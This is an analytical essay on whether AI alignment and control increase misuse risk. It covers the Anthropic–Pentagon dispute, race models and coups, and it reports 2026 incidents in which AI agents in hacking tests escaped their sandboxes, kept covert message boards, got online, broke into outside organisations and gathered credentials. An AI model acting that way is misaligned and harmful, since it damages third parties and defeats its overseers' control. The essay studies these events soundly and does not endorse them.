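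Other kinds of harm require much less obedience from an AI. A terrorist who wants to make a poison may need only a few correct answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that partial alignment could leave both dangers in place, with a system obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack but not obedient enough to rule out that it pursues its own aims.

They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI shares the goals its operators have at one moment, from dynamic alignment, in which it adapts as those goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to people trying to take power, because they have to change their plans when opponents react. It is also what most customers want from an assistant.

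### What particular techniques do

The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the company trains its AI to produce answers that this model scores highly. Constitutional AI is a variation in which a language model supplies the feedback. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.

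All of these methods can also be used to make a model behave worse. For example, a developer can make a model more dishonest by weakening the same internal pattern that makes it more honest when strengthened. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method lowers the barrier to training systems that behave as their makers intend, including "pernicious systems".

How much a technique helps misuse depends on who can apply it. Any user of a model can attempt a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. Retraining a model with feedback requires permission to adjust it, which some companies sell. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, so only the developer can do it unless the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) have been published or stolen.

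Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the danger of misuse by ordinary users comes mainly from training AI to be helpful and honest. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that had never learned to be helpful would be of little use to a terrorist even without that training. Refusals offer hardly any protection against developers, or a government that coerces them, because the same training techniques can remove them. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct its goals, allows a developer to fix a mistake but also allows a usurper to install new goals.

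They conclude that some influential techniques probably do increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call this speculative. The argument is strongest for misuse by developers and governments, and weaker for misuse by outsiders, because a successful jailbreak is a failure to make the AI do what its developer wanted. If a company made its AI's refusals unbreakable, the AI would be better aligned with the company and harder for the public to misuse. Similarly, a permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon, stops a rogue crew from using the weapon but doesn't stop a reckless president from ordering its use.

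There is little direct evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two experiments from 2024 that compared biological attack plans made by people with a language model to plans made by people with only the internet. Neither found a significant difference. Tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 found more evidence that models could help. But models also become more helpful as they become more capable, so these tests can't show how much of the change comes from alignment.

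### Arguments that don't depend on obedience

In *ASI Existential Risk: Reconsidering Alignment as a Goal* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give people, and that too much of the debate is about whether it would escape control. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and by one historian's account police found enough of its nerve gas to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. The death toll wasn't higher largely because the cult was incompetent, a problem that a superintelligent adviser would remedy.

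Nielsen doesn't expect aligned systems to prevent this by refusing requests. Militaries and open-source groups will want fewer restrictions, and developers can cheaply reuse the techniques behind "safe" models to build less safe ones. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for making pandemic agents. Nielsen therefore thinks much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer without making the world less vulnerable to them. His claim is about timing, and if superintelligence is coming anyway, a delay of a few years helps only if governments use the time to build defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

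*The Alignment Trap* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to the old worry about self-deterrence. It raises the question of who will control controllable AI, and suggests that governments and companies hesitate to rely heavily on systems they might lose control of, a reason for hesitation that safety research removes. This is plausible for the most sensitive tasks, but doubts about control haven't kept AI out of government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, even though such models are known to sometimes depart from their trainers' goals.

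The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make a different argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Philosophical Studies, 2025), one that doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. They assume that AI will eventually fail badly whatever we do, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. On those assumptions, safety work makes things worse, just as equipment that helps a climber get higher makes an inevitable fall more deadly.

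Suppose an AI's capacity for harm doubles every year, starting at one unit. Without safety work, the AI fails after two years and does 4 units of harm. With safety work, it fails after five years and does 32 units. If safety work also has some chance of preventing the failure altogether, that chance must exceed 87.5% for expected harm to fall below 4 units. The conclusion changes if the harm levels off, or if people use the extra three years to limit the damage. Guided bombs and nuclear locks are weak precedents for this argument because it concerns the harm per failure, not how often people choose to use something.

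### Reliability and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of unreliability as a reason not to use AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree.

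Anthropic refused to let its AI run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to run them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

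If that research succeeded, Anthropic would lose its main stated reason for refusing. In the decision rule, better reliability lowers the threshold for use, and Anthropic, as a supplier, applied that reasoning to its own product. The company could still refuse because Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons need proper oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet. How much this condition would limit use depends on the meaning of "proper oversight", which the statement doesn't define. A yearly audit would restrain the weapons very little, and if a person had to review each attack, they would no longer be fully autonomous.

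The main objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, is that AI would be effective at it. Amodei explained that under current law, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information than its user intended. Better reliability would remove that problem but make AI more effective for mass surveillance, so surveillance fits the argument about aligned AI and misuse much better than autonomous weapons do.

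A company has described conditions under which it might supply a weapon it now refuses to supply, but that isn't evidence that reliability has led to more use. The Pentagon demanded permission without waiting for better reliability. Its demand isn't a plan to build a particular weapon, but it suggests that the company required more reliability than the Pentagon did.

### When a safeguard looks like a fault

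On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the military to spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and found that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic. Her order describes the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a top-secret clearance while the restrictions were in force.

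On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought there was enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations. In the opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length, the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the point about access to deployed models, they replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever.

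The Pentagon's complaint closely resembles the Joint Chiefs' objection to nuclear locks, because both concern the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. Pentagon official Emil Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports connected the episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software.

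The government that owned the nuclear weapons also controlled the PAL codes, whereas Anthropic, a private company, set the limits on its AI. Hegseth told the company's representatives that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. One supplier's refusal will therefore reduce the military use of AI only if its competitors also refuse or their products are clearly worse. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or be labelled a threat.

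On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's decision, which concerns a separate designation, remained in effect after the September ruling.

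### Safeguards as a condition of release

The AI counterpart of dispersal is a company releasing a model to the public. Leading developers have published safety frameworks that sort models by how dangerous their abilities are and require stronger safeguards for the more dangerous ones. Such a framework can stop a release, but it also specifies what the company has to build before the release can go ahead.

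Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The company had not established that Opus 4 could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It added classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about such weapons, and strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI also took the precaution of treating its agent as having high capability in biology, and released it with extra monitoring and training to refuse dangerous requests.

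Both releases resemble Kennedy's decision in 1962 to resume sending warheads for allied forces before the locks arrived. The companies' sequence was safer, because their new safeguards were working on the day of release. But the increase in scale is very different. Locks that removed about two-thirds of the risk per weapon would have offset the planned growth in allied warheads. If a company moves from 10,000 testers to 10 million customers who are, on average, equally likely to attempt misuse, its safeguards have to cut misuse per person by 99.9% to keep the total from rising.

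Under their own rules, the companies could not have put models judged this dangerous on general sale without safeguards, so the safeguards did permit wider use. It is less certain that they caused the wider use. Both companies were acting on suspicion, and might have judged the same test results less cautiously if they had not had safeguards ready. Competition would have pushed them to do so. Companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also finds limited evidence on how well leading developers' safety measures work over the long term. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Kennedy's officials felt similar pressure from promises they had already made to allies.

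### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, of the RAND Corporation, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". Companies that run models on their own computers already have a similar kind of lock, because customers send in questions without holding the model, and the company can cut them off. It is harder to control people who hold the model's weights or the specialised chips that run it.

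*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (RAND, 2024) describes one possible lock for AI chips. A chip would run at full speed only with a valid licence that its owner had to renew periodically, so a stolen or smuggled chip would soon slow down. As with a nuclear lock, much would depend on how hard it was to bypass and on who issued the licences. A government that could switch off chips abroad would have leverage over its allies as well as thieves.

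The report's stated purpose, in its subtitle, is to develop technical solutions to exempt chips from American export controls. So people who design such a lock expect it to make wider sales acceptable, much as nuclear locks were supposed to make it safer to send warheads to allies. Their expectation isn't evidence that governments would allow more exports, and the nuclear record gives some reason to doubt it, because the number of American warheads in Europe levelled off as locks became more common there.

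### Whether AI targeting means more strikes

Guided bombs improve precision, whereas AI targeting tools help choose the aim point and so affect targeting accuracy. These tools search satellite images, intercepted calls and other records for possible targets, rank them, and pass them to people who approve or reject each attack.

Whether faster analysis leads to more strikes depends on what limited the number before. If an air force has plenty of bombs but too few known targets, faster analysis allows more attacks. If it is short of aircraft, munitions or permission, faster analysis mostly lets it attack sooner or with a smaller staff.

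Israel's wars in Gaza provide the best evidence that AI can remove a shortage of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the May 2021 war a new system produced 100 in a day, and Israel attacked half of them. In April 2024 the magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers and reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools to help analysts.

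Lavender probably contributed to more strikes during the war, because people would have needed far longer to compile such a list. But the rules also changed after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The same officers said that commanders had been willing to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. Without that permission, most names on the list would have been of little use for bombing, so AI and policy each made the other more destructive, though neither explains why Israel went to war.

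American evidence is mostly about speed and labour. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an army corps using Maven, an AI-assisted system, had roughly matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting staff with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In March 2026, during the war on Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that people still made the final decisions.

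Up to 6 April those forces hit about 340 targets a day. This rate alone doesn't show that AI increased the number of strikes. In 1991 American-led forces dropped thousands of bombs a day on Iraq without such tools, because they had thousands of aircraft and a long list of targets prepared over several months. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need to know how many targets planners in 2026 would have found without it, and whether they had enough munitions to strike more than they did. Until researchers know this, the argument that AI leads to more strikes rests mainly on Gaza, where the difficulty of finding targets had limited the number of strikes.

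### What competitors do when safety becomes cheaper

Risk compensation could also affect the companies that build AI. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and four colleagues in which developers choose between safety and performance. The higher the performance, the lower the maximum safety a developer can achieve. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, which would reduce risk if developers kept building the same systems. But each developer also wants to beat its rivals, so they give up some of the added safety for higher performance.

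In this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough. This depends on how much room developers have to improve performance. If they are already building the most capable systems they can, they can't trade the extra safety for performance, and risk falls. Oddly, this implies that small safety improvements help most when companies care least about safety, since careless companies are already at the limit. If companies have been holding back, only large improvements are sure to help. Total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

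A related model shows how much of the benefit might be lost. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each firm divide its computing power between safety, *X<sub>s</sub>*, and performance, *X<sub>p</sub>*, which produce

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

Here *p* is the firm's performance, not a probability, and *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 6 means a six-in-seven chance of avoiding one. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. If no firm causes a disaster, the winner receives a prize. Otherwise, every firm suffers a loss.

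Jensen and colleagues study changes in the price of computing power, but their equations also show what happens when safety itself becomes cheaper, which means a higher *A*. Take two identical firms, with *α* and *β* at one half, *θ* at 1, and a disaster that costs each firm as much as winning is worth. When neither firm can do better by changing its plans, the odds satisfy

$$\frac{A}{B} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{s-5}{6}}$$

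With *A*/*B* at 2.45, *s* is 6 and the chance that at least one firm causes a disaster is 27%. If a breakthrough doubles *A*, each firm spends 2.2 times as much on performance and 13% less on safety, so *s* rises only to about 7.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 22%. If the firms had kept their spending the same, *s* would have doubled to 12 and the chance would have fallen to 15%. The breakthrough still makes disaster less likely, but competition removes about 60% of the reduction. Other values of *θ* and of the cost of disaster would give different results.

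Progress on safety can also make firms more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race ahead or advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

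In the simplest version, where the risk is constant above the threshold, two firms starting level at the threshold do better by pacing than by racing if the yearly disaster rate is greater than

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

In this model, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If *α* − *β* is 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing is better for both firms when the disaster rate exceeds 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, the threshold drops to 2%, because the firms give up less growth by waiting. Even when both firms would gain from pacing, one may still be tempted to race. When the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome.

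The two kinds of model differ on what safety research does. In Trager's, it lets a firm build a more powerful system at the same risk, which gives the firm a reason to build more capable systems, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the level of capability that carries no risk, so a firm can keep increasing capability without taking that risk. Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model even when safety is advancing quickly, because a firm that can hide its progress until release has time to build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both kinds of model describe incentives and contain no data on what AI companies have done.

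## Where the comparison with AI fails

An unguided bomb does nothing until somebody drops it, so a government that doesn't trust it can leave it in a warehouse. A capable AI system may do harm by itself if people control it poorly, and companies have released AI widely without solving the problem of control. These differences weaken the worry that better control leads to more harm, but other differences strengthen it.

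### Harm that nobody ordered

Better control of AI would reduce the danger of losing control of it, meaning that the AI acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Stored bombs hardly pose this danger. In an invented example, poorly controlled AI brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe from loss of control and a 2% chance of one from misuse, while well-controlled AI brings chances of 1% and 8%. If at most one of these catastrophes can happen, better control lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 22% to 9%.

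| | Loss of control | Misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor control | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| Good control | 1% | 8% | 9% |

Misuse becomes four times as likely, as the critics fear, but the total falls by more than half. Control lowers the total unless the chance of misuse rises above 21%, more than ten times the original level. For an unguided bomb, the loss-of-control column would be close to zero in both rows, so control would have to offset any extra use by making each use less harmful.

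The result depends heavily on the 20% chance that poorly controlled AI causes a catastrophe by itself. If that chance is below 7% and the other figures stay the same, good control raises the total risk. People who find rogue AI far-fetched therefore have more reason to worry about obedient AI. The two kinds of catastrophe may also differ in severity. With the figures in the table, control does more harm than good only if a catastrophe from misuse is more than about three times as bad as one from loss of control.

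Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss two reasons to think that misaligned AI is less dangerous than people fear. An AI might gain little from seizing extreme power when moderate power would serve its goal about as well. Or it might have learned many separate habits for particular situations, with no single goal that it pursues everywhere. They answer that an AI able to plan would still recognise that power is useful, and that training could produce power-seeking habits if those habits brought success. They consider the argument for an AI takeover credible but not established.

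Events in the summer of 2026 showed that AI can do serious harm that nobody ordered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models' hacking skills. The company had set up the agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages in a service for installing software, and used the same service to get online. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck went looking for the answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

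Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of the power-seeking that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss. But the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test, so the incident is much better evidence that AI can do harm no one ordered than that such harm is likely to become a catastrophe.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had wrongly been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and Anthropic at first mostly blamed such operational mistakes. In a later assessment, it added a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also been reckless and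 biased in reading the evidence. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

Biological weapons are the closest precedent. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, although nobody had decided to use it. Unlike anthrax, AI agents can look for another way out after engineers close the first one. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the software service in early July, which erased the agents' messages, but within days the agents had a new message board and were online again.

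### Poor control has not kept AI out of use

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Its existing products stayed on sale during the pauses. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

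Making AI more reliable can increase its use less if many people already use it despite its unreliability. If 80% of the people who could use AI for a task already do, perfect reliability could raise the number of users by at most a quarter. If only 2% do, the number could rise fiftyfold. The worry that reliability will increase use is therefore weaker for common tasks such as programming than for tasks where people still hold back from using AI, such as running the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support.

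Nielsen doubts that people hold back much even when the stakes are highest. He points to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. The example is weaker than he suggests, because by most accounts the version that entered service left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Soviet planners had considered full automation and decided against it.

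The pauses are also evidence that poor control makes a difference. OpenAI accepted delays and considerable expense, and released Astra only after deciding that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. If Astra had behaved like the older model, OpenAI might well have waited longer, so better control probably brought the release forward. Even without better control, however, the delay would probably have lasted only weeks or months.

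A stronger reply is that the AI people use every day is already fairly well controlled. ChatGPT became popular in 2022 after OpenAI used human feedback to train it to follow instructions. The models in the 2026 incidents had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that its normal instructions and software could make such break-ins more than a hundred times less likely. Earlier progress on control may be one reason AI is so widely used, so the popularity of today's AI doesn't show that people would have accepted AI without such training.

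Governments could also fine developers for poor control. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which could begin in December 2026 or January 2027 and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. However, the law exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. If the Commission imposes fines, developers will have more reason to hold back models they can't control, and progress on control will have more influence on what they release.

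### An AI that refuses

Developers can train AI to refuse harmful orders, which a bomb can't do. An AI can therefore behave well by disobeying its operator. Better guidance makes a missile more useful to anyone who fires it, but training could make an AI more reliable for a chemist while making it less useful to a poisoner.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use this possibility to argue that some approaches to alignment need not raise the risk of misuse. If developers aligned an AI with everyone whose interests matter morally, and not only with its operators, helping a few people subjugate the rest would not count as aligned behaviour. They also suggest giving AI limited goals, because an AI whose goal must be achieved by tonight has less use for unlimited power than one whose goal is open-ended. Research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs,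 could make jailbreaks harder without making the AI easier to redirect.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence that AI agents can refuse to take part in an attack, though people can't yet rely on them to do so. Several OpenAI agents found the message board, judged the hacking unethical and took no part. Another hesitated because it had no permission to harm real systems, then went ahead after a different agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when researchers restarted the episode from earlier points, it continued in most of the new runs.

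Training has made models better at refusing human users. When OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and its predecessor 59%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight for an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals, and two for a better than even chance with the older model. Real attackers would also have to get past separate monitoring systems, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

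The main objection is that whoever trains the model chooses what it refuses and can change this later, whereas a commander whose soldier refuses an order on grounds of conscience has to find another soldier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this control over the model makes misuse more likely in practice than their abstract argument suggests.

An AI that resisted retraining would solve this problem, but its developers would have to choose its goals well the first time. Refusal considerably weakens the worry about ordinary users. It weakens the worry about developers and governments only if someone else can check what they train the AI to refuse, or if people are willing to trust an AI they can't correct.

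Nielsen adds that unrestricted AI is easier to build, because learning as much as possible about the world is a clear aim, while people will always disagree about what an AI should withhold. A reader of his essay replied that developers could align a very capable AI to the principle that it shouldn't create technologies faster than human institutions can handle them. That would address Nielsen's fear of dangerous inventions if every developer adopted the principle, but a single developer could still build an AI without it.

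### Replacing the people who could refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the building. Many soldiers were slow to act and avoided using force, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. If Yoon had been able to send machines that obeyed every order, they might have prevented the vote.

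Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to those leaders. Such systems would pass security tests and reveal their loyalty only after the armed forces depended on them. A small group could also keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design.

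This makes the worry stronger for AI than for any of the weapons. Guided bombs reduced the number of people needed to carry out an attack, and AI is reducing the number needed to plan targets. But leaders still need pilots, mechanics and police officers. A nuclear lock can stop a crew from firing without permission, but it doesn't force the crew to obey an order to fire.

Suppose a coup needs ten units to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If AI replaces eight of the units and each AI unit obeys 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 59%. The independence assumption exaggerates the change. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Units therefore tend to obey or refuse together, so all ten human units would obey more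 than 11% of the time. But a coup can also collapse once a few units hesitate, and machines that obey regardless of who seems likely to win would remove that weakness.

AI could also refuse to help with a coup, perhaps more dependably than a frightened conscript. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt rules against helping with coups and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one. These measures would have to be in place before a leader had reason to oppose them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments may resist limits set by a supplier. AI can't yet replace most of the people a government needs to hold a capital city, so there is still time to introduce these measures.

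### Copying the weapon and leaving the lock behind

Nuclear locks gain much of their value from physical custody. A thief needs time to get past the lock on a stolen warhead, and guards may recover the warhead first because its owner can see that it is gone. A thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The thief can also make any number of further copies, and guards cannot recover them all.

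Copying an AI also preserves the control that makes it useful but not the control over who may use it. The copy keeps the training that made the model reliable, but the developer can no longer monitor its users or cut them off, and those users can cheaply remove its refusals. By contrast, engineers can build a nuclear lock so that tampering ruins the weapon. Copying therefore strengthens the worry, because a thief can benefit permanently from work on reliability even if the safeguards that justified releasing the model are gone.

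Theft is a realistic danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that training a leading model already cost about $100 million by 2024, and that even the CIA and the National Security Agency have suffered serious breaches. Unlike a warhead, an AI can also weaken the security around itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model most responsible, and Anthropic now counts the possibility that its own models will hack their way out among its security risks.

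Physical custody is still possible for the chips that run AI. A stolen model is of limited use without enough computing power, and governments can track large collections of chips more easily than files. But this protection weakens as capable models come to need less computing power. OpenAI expects that many other models, including openly available ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of its own, so keeping one company's weights secret mainly delays the spread of those abilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and favours building defences across society. For hacking, that could mean finding and repairing weak software before attackers have equally good models.

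Open release also has an advantage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates the concentration of power that a would-be dictator needs. Publishing a model's weights gives others a chance to resist and helps independent researchers study the model. Open release could therefore reduce the danger from dictators while increasing the danger from terrorists. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz similarly suggested in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely. But he was thinking of governments that could deter one another by threatening retaliation, and it is hard to retaliate against an anonymous person with a copied model.

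### When most use is harmless

Almost every use of a bomb in war is meant to do damage. Most people use AI for tasks such as writing a program or translating a letter, so more use isn't bad in itself. Satellite navigation is a better comparison for AI than satellite-guided bombs are. The American military developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces, but drivers all over the world now depend on it, so the total use of GPS doesn't measure the harm done by the bombs it guides.

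The total harm from AI depends on the number of harmful uses rather than the number of uses. Suppose people make a billion requests a day and one in a million, or 1,000, is harmful. If better control triples the number of requests and halves the harmful share, there will be 1,500 harmful requests a day, but also about two billion more harmless ones. Most people would accept that trade if the extra 500 harmful requests were attempts at petty fraud, but not if one of them led to a pandemic. The civilian benefits therefore weaken the worry about everyday misuse much more than the worry about rare catastrophes.

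AI's benefits also make it harder to restrain. Nixon gave up biological weapons at little cost to the American economy, but a government that gave up advanced AI would lose new medicines and much economic growth. Nielsen compares AI with quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and modern materials but also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. Millions of ordinary customers help pay for AI that a few people may misuse, whereas armies pay for their own guided bombs.

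In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier general-purpose technologies, with inequality among the main ones. If they are right, drastic measures to stop superintelligent AI from escaping control would make matters worse, and governments should concentrate on making society more resilient. Their advice is persuasive for familiar harms such as fraud, but riskier for a threat that could do irreversible damage before anyone had time to adapt.

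Civilian AI can also do harm when nobody misuses it and it works as its designers intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that helped American health providers decide which patients needed extra care. The software used the cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill they were. But the health system spent far less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. More hospitals might have bought a version that predicted costs more reliably, and the same mistake would then have affected more patients.
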